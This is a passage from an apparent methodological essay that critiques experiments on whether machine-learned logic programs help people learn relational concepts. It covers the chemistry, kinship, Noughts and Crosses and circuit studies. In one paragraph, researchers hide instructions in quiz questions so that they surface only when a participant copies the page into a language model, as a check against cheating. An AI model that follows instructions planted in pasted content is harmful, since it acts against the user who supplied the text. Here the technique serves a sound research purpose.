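The explained group saw the observations, the test results and the rules together. This design suits a scientist who already has some data and wants to know what reading the program would add. It also fits Michie's wording, which requires only that people do better than they would with the data alone. But the experiment can't show whether the rules would have been enough on their own, because some students may have understood them only because they could check them against pairs such as ac and an. The 2025 definition describes people who study the machine's output, so testing it as written would require a group that had the rules and the observations but no labelled pairs.

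In the kinship experiment, students saw a family tree next to the facts, but the printed chemistry material has only lists. If someone drew the 21 reactions as arrows between substances, every exothermic pair would be two arrows apart, and more than one student in 22 might notice. A diagram would presumably have helped the explained group too, so it is hard to predict how the difference between the groups would change. But the low unaided score comes from students who had to find a pattern in a network by reading a list of its links.

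Muggleton and colleagues write that there were four positive and four negative test results, but the material they print has five of each. The fifth exothermic pair, aa and ag, is the only one that shows two q2 steps in a row. If the students saw only the first four, they had no example of one of the four rules the researchers tested them on.

Metagol's rules were also exactly right. The explanatory effect is measured by scoring people against the true relation, so it combines how well they understood the program with how accurate the program was. If a learned program is right on 80 per cent of new cases, someone who understands and follows it perfectly will score 80 per cent. If self-learners score 85 per cent, the program counts as harmful. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis holds only when the machine learning is effective. With an imperfect program, an experimenter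 could mark the answers against both the truth and the program's own predictions. The second score would show whether people had understood the program, even if it had misled them.

No group received a rule written by a person. A chemist who had found the pattern would have written something like "Y is exactly two steps on from X" rather than list four cases. A group given that sentence might have done better than 4.33, and the difference would have measured what people lose by reading the rules in Metagol's form. The researchers already knew the relation, so they could have written Metagol's four lines themselves, and the participants would have seen the same page. The scores therefore show what people gain from being given correct rules. The claim about machine learning also depends on the separate fact that Metagol can find those rules from the examples.

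In 2025, Muggleton and colleagues published a trial on finding faults in circuits. Of the 144 people they analysed, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also read explanations that language models had written from learned programs, and 42 instead read short explanations that an expert had based on the same programs. Having three groups makes it easier to interpret a failure of the machine-written explanations. If people learn from the expert's text but not from the machine's, the strategy is teachable and the fault lies in the wording. If they learn from neither, the strategy may be too hard, or people may already learn most of it from the examples. The trial found no significant overall difference between the three groups. Both groups that read explanations also saw highlights in their visual feedback that the self-learners did not, so even a positive result would not have shown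 whether the text or the highlighting had helped.

In most of these designs, the groups also differ in how much time they spend. Reading rules takes time, and people who spend longer on a page may learn more from everything on it, including the data. In the chemistry experiment, the unrelated task equalised the time before the rules appeared, at least roughly, but not the time spent on the chemistry, since the first group had already worked on the observations and taken a test before seeing the rules. To interpret the comparison between 1.76 and 4.33, a reader needs to know how long the self-learners studied the data before their test and how long the others studied the data and rules before theirs. The article gives only the total of about 20 minutes. One remedy is to give the self-learners additional examples to study while the explained group reads the rules, so that both groups have new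 and relevant material for the same length of time.

### Concepts that are hard to find but easy to apply

Muggleton and colleagues infer from the chemistry scores that some relational concepts are hard for people to learn from examples but easy to understand once they have an abstract explanation. If they are right, designers of learning systems can expect a readable program to be most useful for concepts of this kind.

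Counting the possibilities makes the first half of the claim easy to believe. If a student considers only chains of one, two or three steps forward from X to Y, where each step is either q1 or q2, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 chains. The definition of exothermic could be any combination of one or more of them, which gives 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 candidates. Each of the five exothermic pairs is connected by just one chain, and together these pairs require all four two-step chains. The pairs that are not exothermic rule out a single q1 step and three q1 steps in a row. The other eight chains remain undecided, so 2⁸ = 256 definitions agree with all ten test results. Metagol's answer is the shortest of these. A student who thought that a single q2 step was also exothermic would have the wrong rule, even though it fits the data.

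An ILP system handles this because its templates allow only a few forms of rule and because it looks for small programs first. Ai and colleagues cite research suggesting that people also search through a pool of hypotheses in some order of preference. A student whose preferences happen to suit the problem may find the answer quickly, while others run out of time. Applying the rules requires no such search. To decide whether aa and al are exothermic, a student lists what aa turns into (ac and ae) and checks whether either turns into al.

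Psychologists have directly compared the two ways of learning, with a person in place of the machine. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet*, Chopra, Tessler and Goodman (2019) had one participant learn a Boolean concept from examples. A Boolean concept combines simple features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", as in "red and not square". The participant then taught the concept to a second one in free conversation, and both took the same test on new items. Conversation passed on concepts efficiently. However, the teachers first had to learn their concepts from examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that people can't find that way. For those, the teacher has to be a machine or a person who already knows the answer.

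How much words help also depends on the concept and on who chooses the examples. Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers (2019), in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words*, examined how the efficiency of examples and definitions varies with the rule being taught. Later research on the same question found that teaching by example becomes less effective as more features vary between items, while teaching in words does not. This supports Muggleton and colleagues, since extra features give a learner more hypotheses to search without lengthening a stated rule. But when teachers could produce as much material as they liked, their students did almost equally well from examples and from words, and best from both together.

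That last result matters for interpreting the self-learning group, because training data need only be sufficient for the machine and may not be the examples a teacher would choose. Someone who knew the chemistry rule might place a two-step pair next to a one-step pair that begins with the same substance, then add a three-step pair, and many more students might work out the rule. The ultra-strong criterion doesn't require a comparison with students given such examples, because it concerns the data from which the machine learned. But the comparison would show whether the concept is hard to work out from examples in general or only from the machine's training data.

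The second half of the claim, that such concepts are easy to apply once someone has stated them, holds only where people can readily check the conditions. In the chemistry problem, people compare two-letter names. Rocks are harder. Meagher, McDaniel and Nosofsky explain in *Effects of Feature Highlighting and Causal Explanations on Category Learning* that objects in natural-science categories have many complex dimensions that people must perceive, evaluate and combine, and that the boundaries between categories are often fuzzy. A teacher can describe and illustrate the telltale features of a type of rock, but students still have to learn to see them. Psychologists distinguish such categories, for which people combine information from many examples, from rule-based categories, whose members share characteristics that are easy to put into words. A learned program is most likely to help with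 rule-based categories.

People who are told a rule may not follow it. Experiments on category learning have repeatedly found that people who know an explicit rule are still influenced by how similar a new item is to earlier ones, even when the rule mentions only one feature and similarity is irrelevant. In the chemistry problem, a student with all four rules might still accept a pair because its names resemble those of an exothermic pair on the list.

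Judging by the chemistry scores, the rules do not seem to have been easy to apply, even though they were only four lines long and contained no recursion, and all of the students knew Prolog. Students who received the rules straight away got 62 per cent of the answers right, and those who had first worked on the data got 75 per cent. The average was 84 per cent in the earlier experiment on the grandparent problem, which has the same structure, although half of those students had familiar names to help them and some had a shorter version of the program. Scores also varied widely among the chemistry students who received the rules straight away (mean 4.33, standard deviation 2.39), so some of them probably applied the rules almost perfectly while others could hardly use them.

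## Choosing the new cases

The chemistry students' scores come from seven questions, and a different seven could have greatly widened or nearly closed the gap between the groups. Before trusting a gap, a reader needs to know how the experimenter chose the questions and what score people could reach on them without understanding the program.

### Why the cases must be new

A student given only the ten chemistry test results could memorise them and get all ten right without knowing what makes a pair exothermic. Questions about other pairs show whether the student has found a rule.

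Sometimes the material people study even contains the test answers. LIME, a popular explanation method, lists the features of an input that counted most towards the output, and its usual display includes the predicted output, so anyone tested on that same input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, name three earlier studies that tested people on the same items they had explained. Their own study tested how well people predict a neural network's output on new inputs after seeing explanations of its output on others. *ConSim* (2025) likewise defines its test as a learning phase followed by an evaluation phase with different samples.

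The chemistry test may have included a case that the students had already seen. Muggleton and colleagues print the kinship questions and describe the chemistry questions as isomorphic to them, so only the names should differ. In the two-letter code they had used for the family tree, John is ae and Sam is ap. If they translated the questions name by name, the question about John and Sam became one about ae and ap, a pair on the students' list of exothermic pairs. The list would also have contained half the answer to two other questions.

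### What random sampling would do

The definition of comprehension requires a random sample from the program's domain. The 17 people in the family tree form 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs of different people. Jake and Matilda have four grandchildren each, and Bill, Alice, John and Mary have two each, so p holds for 16 pairs. Someone who always answers "false" is right about the other 256, or 94 per cent, which is only six points less than someone with perfect understanding would score. If an experimenter drew seven pairs at random, there would be about a 65 per cent chance of drawing no grandparent pairs, in which case the person who always answers "false" would get full marks.

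The figure of 94 per cent also depends on the size of the tree. Nobody has more than four grandparents, so in a group of n people at most 4/(n − 1) of the pairs are true. In a village of a thousand people that is 0.4 per cent, so always answering "false" would be at least 99.6 per cent accurate. The rule applies to families of any size, and the definition does not specify which families to sample from or how often. An experimenter who picks cases at random therefore still has to decide this, and the decision largely determines the score.

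Literal random sampling still has a use. If a chemist really met exothermic pairs 6 per cent of the time, assuming that no pair is exothermic would be right 94 per cent of the time, and a learned program could hardly improve on that. But a single accuracy figure would not show that the chemist had missed every exothermic reaction.

### The questions that students answered

In the printed questionnaire for grandparent, by contrast, the right answer is "true" for Bill and Bob, Jake and Harry, Mary and Jo, and John and Sam, and "false" only for Bob and Bill. The last two questions each offer a choice of one person, another person, both, or nobody, and the right answer each time is both. A student who ticked "true" throughout and then chose the longest option twice would score six out of seven without reading the program. The 78 students in the kinship experiment averaged 5.9.

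The table shows how well people with different ideas of p would do if they applied those ideas without mistakes. Two of the ideas are rules that chemistry students wrote, translated into family terms: "father's mother", and the very broad rule that excludes only two kinds of pair.

| What the person takes p to mean | Accuracy on all 272 pairs | Printed questions right, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | 100% | 7 |
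| Grandfather | 97% | 5 |
| Father's mother | 96% | 2 |
| No idea, always answers "false" | 94% | 1 |
| Ancestor | 89% | 7 |
| Anyone from an earlier generation | 68% | 7 |
| Any pair except father and child, or mother and father of the same child | 11% | 6 |
| No idea, always answers "true" | 6% | 6 |

The two measures give different results for almost everyone. The student whose rule was "father's mother" would be right about 96 per cent of the pairs in the domain but only two of the printed questions. The student with the very broad rule would be wrong about nearly nine pairs in ten but would get six questions right. Someone who believed that p meant "ancestor" would get full marks on the questionnaire but would do worse on a random sample than someone who always answered "false".

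The choice of questions therefore changes the explanatory effect as well as the scores. Suppose everyone in a self-learning group arrives at "father's mother" and everyone in the explained group understands the program perfectly. The effect is then 71 percentage points on the printed questions and 4 on the whole domain. If the self-learning group arrives at "ancestor" instead, the effect is zero on the printed questions and 11 points on the whole domain. Muggleton and colleagues report that the wrong chemistry rules were often too specific or too general, so it is hard to tell whether the questionnaire raised or lowered the measured effect overall.

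### Guessing and "don't know"

Every question also had a "don't know" option. A person who never used it and guessed every answer would on average score

```
5 × 1/2  +  2 × 1/4  =  3     out of 7
```

The chemistry students who had only the data averaged 1.76, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.8 to 2.7, so bad luck probably doesn't explain why they scored below three. If the researchers did translate the questions name by name, the students could have averaged four by looking up the pairs on the list and guessing the rest.

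People can do worse than guessing if they hold a definite but wrong rule, as the student with "father's mother" did, or if they tick "don't know", which earns nothing. Both probably happened, but "don't know" answers seem to explain much of the low scoring. Nine of the 22 students had just failed to write any rule. The standard deviation (2.07) was also larger than the mean, which on a scale that starts at zero suggests that several students scored zero or close to it. A person who guesses every answer scores zero less than 2 per cent of the time.

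This matters because students who have just read four rules may be more willing to answer than students who have just failed to find any. Part of the gap between 1.76 and 4.33 would then reflect willingness to answer. Muggleton and colleagues don't report the number of "don't know" answers, but the extremes can be calculated. If those answers were spread evenly over the questions, a guess in place of "don't know" would be right three times in seven on average. The table shows what would have happened if everyone had guessed instead.

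| Who ticked "don't know" on every question they missed | Data only | Rules from the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.8 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Both groups | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the students with the data | 4.0 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

The last row is an extreme case, since some of the students with only the data had wrong rules and presumably used them. Being given the rules very likely helped, but the published figures are about as compatible with a benefit of one question out of seven as with a benefit of two and a half.

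The simplest remedy is to make people answer. Hase and Bansal required a prediction on every input, because optional answers flatter an explanation that covers only a few cases: people answer where it applies, skip the rest and look accurate. An experimenter who wants to keep "don't know" can correct for guessing instead. With k options besides "don't know", the marks are

```
right answer    1
don't know      0
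wrong answer   −1/(k − 1)
```

Guessing and "don't know" then both average zero. Willingness to answer can still affect the scores of people who have a vague but useful hunch, since they lose marks by answering "don't know". The correction also assumes that people guess evenly. A student who ticked "true" throughout the printed questionnaire and chose the longest option twice would still get five marks out of seven, so the questions need balancing too.

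Forcing people to answer hides whether they know they are guessing. This matters in practice because a laboratory worker who knows she is guessing can run a small test first, while one who is confidently wrong may not. An experimenter can record this by asking for an answer and then asking how sure the person is.

### Questions that separate right from wrong rules

If half the cases are true and half are false, always giving the same answer scores 50 per cent. With a different mix, it still scores 50 per cent on balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on the true cases and on the false ones. Over the whole family tree, someone who thinks that p means "father's mother" has a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent, and someone who thinks it means "grandfather" has 75 per cent, which seems about right for people who have part of the concept. But someone who thinks it means "ancestor"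 scores 94 per cent, because they correctly reject the 227 of the 256 false pairs in which the first person is not an ancestor of the second.

Balance has a subtler problem when the questions are about pairs. Only six of the 17 people are grandparents, and eight are grandchildren. A participant who answered "true" whenever the first name was among the six and the second among the eight would also reach a balanced accuracy of 94 per cent, without knowing who was whose grandparent.

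Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, found the same weakness in tests of machine-learning models that predict which drugs act on which proteins. On test sets with equal numbers of true and false pairs, crude baselines that used only how often one member of a pair, such as the protein, had appeared in true pairs before did about as well as sophisticated models. On test sets where each drug and each protein appeared about equally often in true and false pairs, the baselines fell almost to chance and a leading model also dropped sharply. No people took part, and a student with ten labelled pairs has far less to count than a model trained on a database. Still, students might well remember that aa was usually exothermic, and balancing the new cases in the same way takes little effort.

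For the family tree, pencil and paper are enough. One suitable list has 32 pairs:

- all 16 grandparent pairs, for which the answer is "true";
- Jake and Matilda, each paired with their great-grandchildren Bob, Jane, Sam and Jo, for which it is "false";
- Bill and Alice, each paired with their children Ted and Megan, and John and Mary, each paired with their children Harry and Susan, for which it is also "false".

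Each of the 14 people on the list appears equally often in true and false pairs. Always answering "true" scores 50 per cent. The rules "ancestor" and "anyone from an earlier generation" also score 50 per cent, because the false pairs are near misses, with one generation too many or too few. The rule "grandfather" scores 75 per cent, and "father's mother" scores 69 per cent.

But no list catches every mistake. Someone who accepted any two people exactly two generations apart would get all 32 right, but would get Bill and Sam wrong, since Bill is two generations above Sam but is not his grandfather. Because the rules are programs, an experimenter can use a computer to find such pairs. The experimenter draws plausible misreadings from the wrong answers in a pilot study, runs each one on all 272 pairs, and picks pairs for which the misreadings give a different answer from the right rule.

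The chemistry material had good near misses, but mostly in the examples students studied rather than in the test questions. The five non-exothermic examples included two pairs one step apart, one pair three steps apart and one exothermic pair in reverse. The only near miss in the printed questions is a reversed pair, so a student who had noticed that one step was too few and three too many could not have shown it.

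Sampling at random within classes of cases lets an experimenter include enough of the rare cases, as hand-picking does, and still estimate accuracy on the whole domain, which hand-picking does not allow. The 272 pairs divide into 16 grandparent pairs, 21 parent pairs, 8 great-grandparent pairs and 227 others. The experimenter draws the same number at random from each class and reports the accuracy in each. Multiplying each accuracy by that class's share of the pairs and adding the results gives an estimate for the whole domain. A person who thinks that p means "ancestor" scores 100, 0, 0 and 100 per cent in the four classes. The weighted total is 89 per cent, as in the table above, but the two zeros show the mistake. In their game experiments, Ai and colleagues similarly used five positions at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the results for each level separately.

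If a learned program makes mistakes, the new cases should also be balanced between those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Otherwise, when the program is right 90 per cent of the time, people who ignore it and give the correct answers will agree with it on 90 per cent of cases and seem to have understood it. Hase and Bansal balanced their test inputs in this way.

### How new is new?

New cases can differ from the old ones a little or a lot. Ai and colleagues made the game positions they used after training by rotating and flipping earlier test positions. The kinship questions were about people whose parents the students could look up while answering. If the names in the chemistry test were translated directly, most of its questions combined substances that had already appeared in labelled pairs. The exception was the question about Mary and Jo, because Mary's counterpart, af, appeared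 only among the reactions.

Computational biologists have a scale for how new a test case is. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* uses a scheme from Park and Marcotte that sorts test pairs by whether both proteins, only one, or neither appeared in the training pairs. According to *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks*, Park and Marcotte found that models did significantly better when the members of the test pairs had also appeared in training. Scores were also lower for new drugs in *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction*, and the researchers regarded the lower scores as the realistic ones.

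The equivalent for people would be a second family, with new names and its own list of parents. The grandparent program runs on it unchanged, so people who have learned the rule should do just as well, apart from slips in reading the new facts. People who have relied on remembered pairs, or on which names tend to come first, should do worse. The test is also fair to the self-learners, because a rule they worked out from examples would apply to the new family too. If each group answered questions on both families, the drop in its score on the second would show how much its score on the first depended on familiar individuals. Applying the rule to a different subject would be a harder test, because it would measure transfer as well as comprehension.

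Hase and Bansal's results suggest that the kind of new case can change which explanations seem to work. They asked people about both separate inputs and edited versions of inputs whose explanations they had seen. One method, which explains an output by showing the most similar example from a stored set, raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on the edited versions and lowered it by 2.6 on the separate inputs. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, this kind of explanation helps people predict the effect of a small change to a familiar case, but not the output for an unfamiliar one.

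## Separating understanding from prior knowledge

Participants can do well on new cases without having learned anything from the program. Someone who has played Noughts and Crosses (tic-tac-toe) since childhood can usually find the winning move in an unfamiliar position, even if the experimenter shows them no rules.

Some participants know the concept before the experiment starts, which leaves them no room to improve. If four in five participants already play perfectly, and explanations raise the accuracy of the others by 20 percentage points, average accuracy rises by only 4 points.

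Other participants recognise the concept after a glance at the program and then answer from what they already know, as some of the kinship students probably did. Their high scores may add to the explanatory effect, but the word "grandparent" would have helped them just as much. An experimenter could check this by adding a group that receives the training data and the name of the relation but no rules. If this group does as well as the group shown the program, people needed the program only to identify the relation.

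### Three trials with Noughts and Crosses

Ai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to teach people Noughts and Crosses. Their ILP system, MIPlain, had learned rules for winning as the first player. The rules describe a position by its pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, for example, the player should make a move that leaves them with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins by completing the other, a trick many children discover by themselves.

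Ai and colleagues tested their explanations on undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Most participants had played reasonably well from the start, and the researchers attributed the result to participants' experience with the game and lack of motivation.

A small payment per right answer might improve the scores of bored participants, but not of those who already play perfectly. The scores from before training could help to decide between these two causes, because if experience was the main one, the explanations should at least have helped the people who started badly. Ai and colleagues give no sample sizes for these trials, so the groups may also have been too small to reveal a modest benefit. Or benefits and harms may have cancelled out, since in later trials with a disguised version of the game, explanations helped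 people with some positions and made them worse at others.

### How the Island Game hides the grid

The disguised version, the Island Game, has three islands with three territories each, and every territory carries the symbols of one or more resources. Players take turns claiming territories and win by holding all three territories of one island or three territories with the same resource.

The grid of Noughts and Crosses has eight winning lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The islands have no territory in common, so they must correspond to three lines that never cross. Only the rows or the columns will do, because each diagonal crosses all of them. If the rows become islands, the remaining five lines become resources, called A to E here:

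```
grid              islands, with the resources of each territory

1  2  3           island 1:   1 (A, D)   2 (B)         3 (C, E)
4  5  6           island 2:   4 (A)      5 (B, D, E)   6 (C)
7  8  9           island 3:   7 (A, E)   8 (B)         9 (C, D)
```

Resource D, for example, is the diagonal through squares 1, 5 and 9. The designer can now shuffle the territories within each island, and the islands themselves, until no straight lines remain. The winning combinations and the pairs stay the same, so MIPlain's rules apply to the Island Game unchanged.

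The disguise changes how hard the game is for people. On the grid, a player sees a line at a glance, but on the islands they have to compare symbols. Ai and colleagues gave participants a practice game against a computer that moved at random, and the screen showed in bold the territories or resources that formed a participant's pairs. Even so, explanations in the Island Game may have helped people partly by pointing out lines, which players of Noughts and Crosses can see for themselves. The disguise also makes the centre square easier to choose. The centre lies on four winning lines, more than any other square, and on the islands it is the only territory with three resources, so a player who prefers territories with many resources will choose it without any idea of strategy.

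### Who sees through a disguise

Problems like these two games are isomorphic, meaning that their solutions and moves correspond one to one. Ai and colleagues take the term from Herbert Simon and John Hayes, who defined it this way in 1976.

Psychologists who study analogy distinguish between noticing that a new problem resembles an old one and using the old solution once the resemblance is clear. Ai and colleagues cite several experiments, including one by Holyoak and Koh (1987), as evidence that superficial similarity strongly influences whether people notice. Once people have consciously recognised the old problem, a different surface doesn't hinder them much. If this is right, then in the Island Game most experienced players lose the benefit of their experience, while the few who recognise the game keep nearly all of it.

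It would therefore be useful to know how many participants recognised Noughts and Crosses in the game. The closing survey had three questions, on gender, age group and education. Participants also described the strategy behind some of their moves and might have mentioned Noughts and Crosses there, but asking everyone directly whether the game reminded them of another would be more reliable. The question should come last, because people who hear it earlier may start looking for a resemblance.

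Private names hide a relation's meaning less effectively, because people can still work it out from the pattern of the facts. In the kinship experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that most students who saw only `q1` and `q2` still described the relations with ordinary family words, though some were more abstract and wrote, for grandparent, that X and Y "are connected via an internode". All of the students had just practised on the relation "sibling", and the facts came with a tree diagram, so families were an obvious guess. That students could work out the meanings without public names may be one reason why those names had such an uneven effect on scores.

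The sorting experiment in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* hid the weights but not the task. Participants knew they were sorting fruits by weight, and they could use any method they liked to do it with a balance scale. Anybody can see the right order of the numbers 4, 6 and 2 immediately, but with fruits of unknown weight people have to make comparisons, which the researchers could record. In pilot trials, participants often used insertion sort, which takes the items one by one and puts each in its place among those already in order. The researchers wanted to teach merge sort, which combines short ordered sequences into longer ones, so they included fruit sequences for which merge sort needs fewer comparisons than insertion sort. This gave participants a reason to change methods.

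### When the disguise misleads

An invented domain can stop people from relying on what they know about families but still let them use other prior knowledge. In the chemistry experiment, the students who had only the data were looking for a rule about heat, and some of them may have already known a little about it.

The heat that a chain of reactions releases is the sum of the heat released at each step. The students' list of test results included the pair ae and ap, which was exothermic, and the pair aj and ap, which was not. The list of reactions gave only one route from ae to ap, through aj:

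```
heat released (ae → ap)  =  heat released (ae → aj)  +  heat released (aj → ap)
       more than 0                     ?                     0 or less
```

Under Metagol's rules, a pair is exothermic if and only if it is exactly two steps apart. Every chain of two steps therefore releases heat but no single step does, which is impossible in real chemistry because heats add up. A student who knows this should conclude that the step from ae to aj releases heat, which is the wrong answer under Metagol's rules.

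Knowing chemistry could also help. A reaction that releases heat in one direction absorbs it in the other, so a student who knew some chemistry would correctly say that reversing an exothermic pair gives one that isn't exothermic. But knowing about heat probably hurt the students who had to find the rule themselves more than it helped them. Students who were shown the rules could apply them without wondering whether they made sense. To that extent, the disguise exaggerates the benefit of seeing the program.

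There is little sign that many students reasoned this way. Muggleton and colleagues print three of the wrong rules. All three concern where substances appear in the lists of reactions, and none mentions energy. Those students seem to have treated the problem as a puzzle about symbols. Still, replacing "exothermic" with a made-up word would have been an easy way to prevent students from using their knowledge of physics, although they might have found the material duller and harder to remember.

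Knowledge of real circuits could also mislead people in the 2025 circuit trial. In the trial's circuits, current flows only in the direction of the arrows, and a bulb lights only if current reaches it through every incoming cable. Someone used to household wiring might expect one live cable to be enough. Ai and colleagues explained these rules to all three groups and checked their understanding with three questions. They took the circuit layouts from the chemical pathways of the bacterium *E. coli*, so few participants can have seen the same networks before.

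### Testing people beforehand

A pre-test measures what people can do before they see any explanation. For their analysis of the Island Game, Ai and colleagues used it to select participants as well as to measure improvement. They kept people who scored within one standard deviation of the mean, which excluded those who already played very well and those who could hardly play at all.

But a pre-test also gives participants practice. Over fifteen positions, an attentive player can work out a good deal about the game, perhaps including its resemblance to Noughts and Crosses. Both groups get the same practice, so the comparison remains fair, but they start training with less to learn.

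The sorting experiment tested whether people learn better if they study merging before sorting or the other way round. A pre-test on sorting would have interfered with this comparison by giving everyone some sorting first, so the researchers used a reasoning test instead. Each item is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last one missing, and the participant has 30 seconds to choose the missing shape from four options. The test lasts eight minutes.

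The researchers kept the 79 of 124 online participants whose accuracy was within one standard deviation of the mean, or between about 49 and 82 per cent. This made the groups more alike in general reasoning, but it could not identify who already knew how to sort efficiently, because a programmer and a bright person who has never programmed may get the same score.

The timing of the measurement also matters. In the circuit trial, Ai and colleagues used performance on the first trial item to divide participants into 56 with a high baseline and 88 with a low one. They report that the trial items came after the learning phases, in which two of the three groups had already read explanations, so the baseline may partly reflect what people had just learned. The proportions of high scorers did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.38), which somewhat eases this concern. But a single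 question is a rough measure of ability, and asking it before the first explanation would have kept the explanations from affecting the baseline.

Random assignment prevents unmeasured differences, such as those in prior knowledge, from systematically favouring one group. In a small experiment, though, one group can still have an advantage by chance. Suppose that 10 of the 43 chemistry students had been exceptionally good at puzzles of this kind. With random groups of 22 and 21, there is about a 28 per cent chance that one group gets at least seven of the ten. A significance test allows for such imbalances, but a pre-test would let the experimenter detect one and adjust for it. Random assignment also doesn't help when everybody already knows the answer, because the groups are evenly matched but neither has anything to learn.

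### Programming skill

Experimenters want participants to have some kinds of knowledge. The students in the kinship and chemistry experiments, for example, had to be able to read Prolog. Otherwise, experimenters couldn't have used their scores to judge whether the rules themselves were hard.

Muggleton and colleagues based the kinship problems on the family trees that teachers commonly use to introduce Prolog. A course that taught students enough Prolog to read the programs may well have included the grandparent program, so requiring that background also made the concepts more familiar. Programs about topics that Prolog courses don't normally cover would have avoided this problem.

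Participants who read explanations in words or pictures don't need to know Prolog, so the experimenter can recruit almost anybody. In the sorting experiment, however, some participants might have been programmers who had already learned merge sort at university. After the last test, the researchers asked whether participants had a computer science degree or a programming certificate, whether they had studied sorting algorithms, and which algorithms on a list they knew or had used. Two names on the list were invented. Anyone who ticked them was probably guessing or exaggerating, so the researchers could treat that person's other answers with caution. These questions miss people who sort efficiently without knowing the method's name, and the recorded comparisons are better evidence about them.

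Online participants can also make up for missing knowledge by asking a chatbot. In some questions in the circuit trial, the researchers hid instructions that would appear only if a participant copied the page into a language model. People who failed too many of these checks, or too many questions about how circuits work, could not continue. Excluding them protects the scores, but it also removes people who found the basic rules confusing and might have needed an explanation most.

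### Comprehension for a particular population

A more basic objection to all these controls is that people understand new things by relating them to what they already know. To follow the grandparent program, for example, a reader must be familiar with relations, variables and the word "if". On this view, trying to separate understanding from prior knowledge means trying to remove something that understanding depends on.

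The definition of comprehensibility already allows for prior knowledge, because it applies to a program and a named population together. Whether a name is public or private also depends on the population, so `q1` could be public in a laboratory where everybody uses it. Ai and colleagues likewise assume that the limit on how many rules people can take in varies between populations. Participants can therefore have prior knowledge, provided that the experimenter draws both groups at random from the same population and its members don't already know the answer. Whatever else they know is then, on average, the same in both groups, so the program accounts for the difference in their results.

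I think this reply is sound, but it obliges the experimenter to say who the population is and to keep to it.

The analysis of the sorting experiment included only the 79 people who scored between about 49 and 82 per cent on a reasoning test. These limits came from the scores of whoever had signed up, so a researcher who followed the same procedure but recruited elsewhere would get different limits and a different population.

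Specifying the population also reveals a drawback of disguising problems. Chemists would use a learned program in drug design, and they would read it using their knowledge of chemistry. A disguised problem measures how well the rules serve readers who can't use that knowledge. A better test for chemists would use a newly learned, unpublished rule about real substances, with their real names. No participant would know the answer in advance, but all could use their training. Half would study the rule and the data, and half would study only the data. If knowing chemistry makes the rule easier to understand, the comparison should include that benefit, since it is real for this population.

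## What participants are shown, and when it harms them

Chemists who test a learned rule might see it as four lines of Prolog, an English sentence, or a diagram with arrows between the substances. Their scores might depend on which form they see, even though the rule is the same. A trial therefore tests one presentation of a program, and if people do badly, the cause may be the program or the presentation.

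Ai writes in *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching* (2023) that experimenters can use the explanatory effect to evaluate explanations "regardless of their representations". This lets them compare code with sentences or pictures, but a result for one does not carry over to the others.

In the kinship and chemistry experiments, participants read the Prolog rules directly, so no translation could hinder their understanding. For the Island Game, the disguised version of Noughts and Crosses, Ai and colleagues translated the rules MIPlain learned into sentences and pictures.

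### From rules to comments on a position

In plain words, MIPlain's rules for the first player are:

```
to win in one move:     complete a line
to win in two moves:    make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs
                        and your opponent with none
to win in three moves:  make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair,
                        so that after your opponent's reply you have no pair
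                        but can win in two moves
```

The third rule is easier to follow on the ordinary grid, with the squares numbered 1 to 9 row by row. Suppose X has square 1 and O has square 2. X takes 7, which makes one pair (1 and 7), and O has to block it at 4. X then takes 9, which makes two new pairs (1 and 9, 7 and 9). O has no pair and can block only one of X's, so X wins on its next turn.

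Ai and colleagues' example explanation shows three pictures of the islands with a comment under each, but does not state this rule in general terms. In the first picture, the player takes a territory and obtains one pair. In the second, the opponent prevents the player from completing it. In the third, the player has two pairs and the opponent has none. A second row shows a wrong move with the comment "Contrast: Not enough pair(s)".

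To justify this format, the researchers cite studies in which people gained little from verbal instructions without a specific problem in front of them, and others in which rules and examples together helped people learn. But the format leaves readers to work out the general rule from comments on particular positions. A reader told "not enough pairs" doesn't learn how many would be enough, or why the right number is one at the first step and two at the third.

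In another respect, the translation is clearer than the program. MIPlain's rule requires only that X has no pair after the opponent's reply, while the comment adds that the opponent has blocked it. Ai and colleagues made manual adjustments when they translated the rules, so those adjustments may account for part of any benefit.

An experimenter could separate the effect of the program from the effect of its presentation by using three groups, as in the circuit trial. One group would see the comments, another would read the general rule in a sentence or two, and the third would get no explanation.

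### The Island Game trial

Ninety people aged from 18 to over 65 took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They took a 15-position test before and after training, with five positions for each length of win. Ai and colleagues kept the tests this short so that the session would take no more than an hour. Only the explained group saw the comments during training.

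They analysed the scores of 58 people whose first-test results were within one standard deviation of the mean, 29 in each group.

| Positions | Reported result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | The explained group did no better than the self-learning group | not significant |
| Win in two moves | After training, the explained group did better than the self-learning group | 0.028 |
| Win in three moves | The explained group did worse after training than before | 0.005 |

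Selecting people by their first-test scores doesn't favour either group, because everyone took that test before anybody saw an explanation. But it limits the conclusions to people of middling ability. The 32 people left out presumably include the strongest players, who would have had the best chance of following the rule for winning in three.

The groups started at a similar level on wins in two, so the comparison after training is fair. If the p-value comes from an ordinary two-sided t-test, the group given explanations scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.1, so the explanations could have made almost no difference or a very large one.

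The result for wins in three answers a different question. Ai and colleagues write that the two groups began at the same level and that the explained group's performance then fell. This is a change within one group. By their own definition, an explanation is harmful if the explained group does worse than the self-learning group, and the two can come apart, as these invented scores show:

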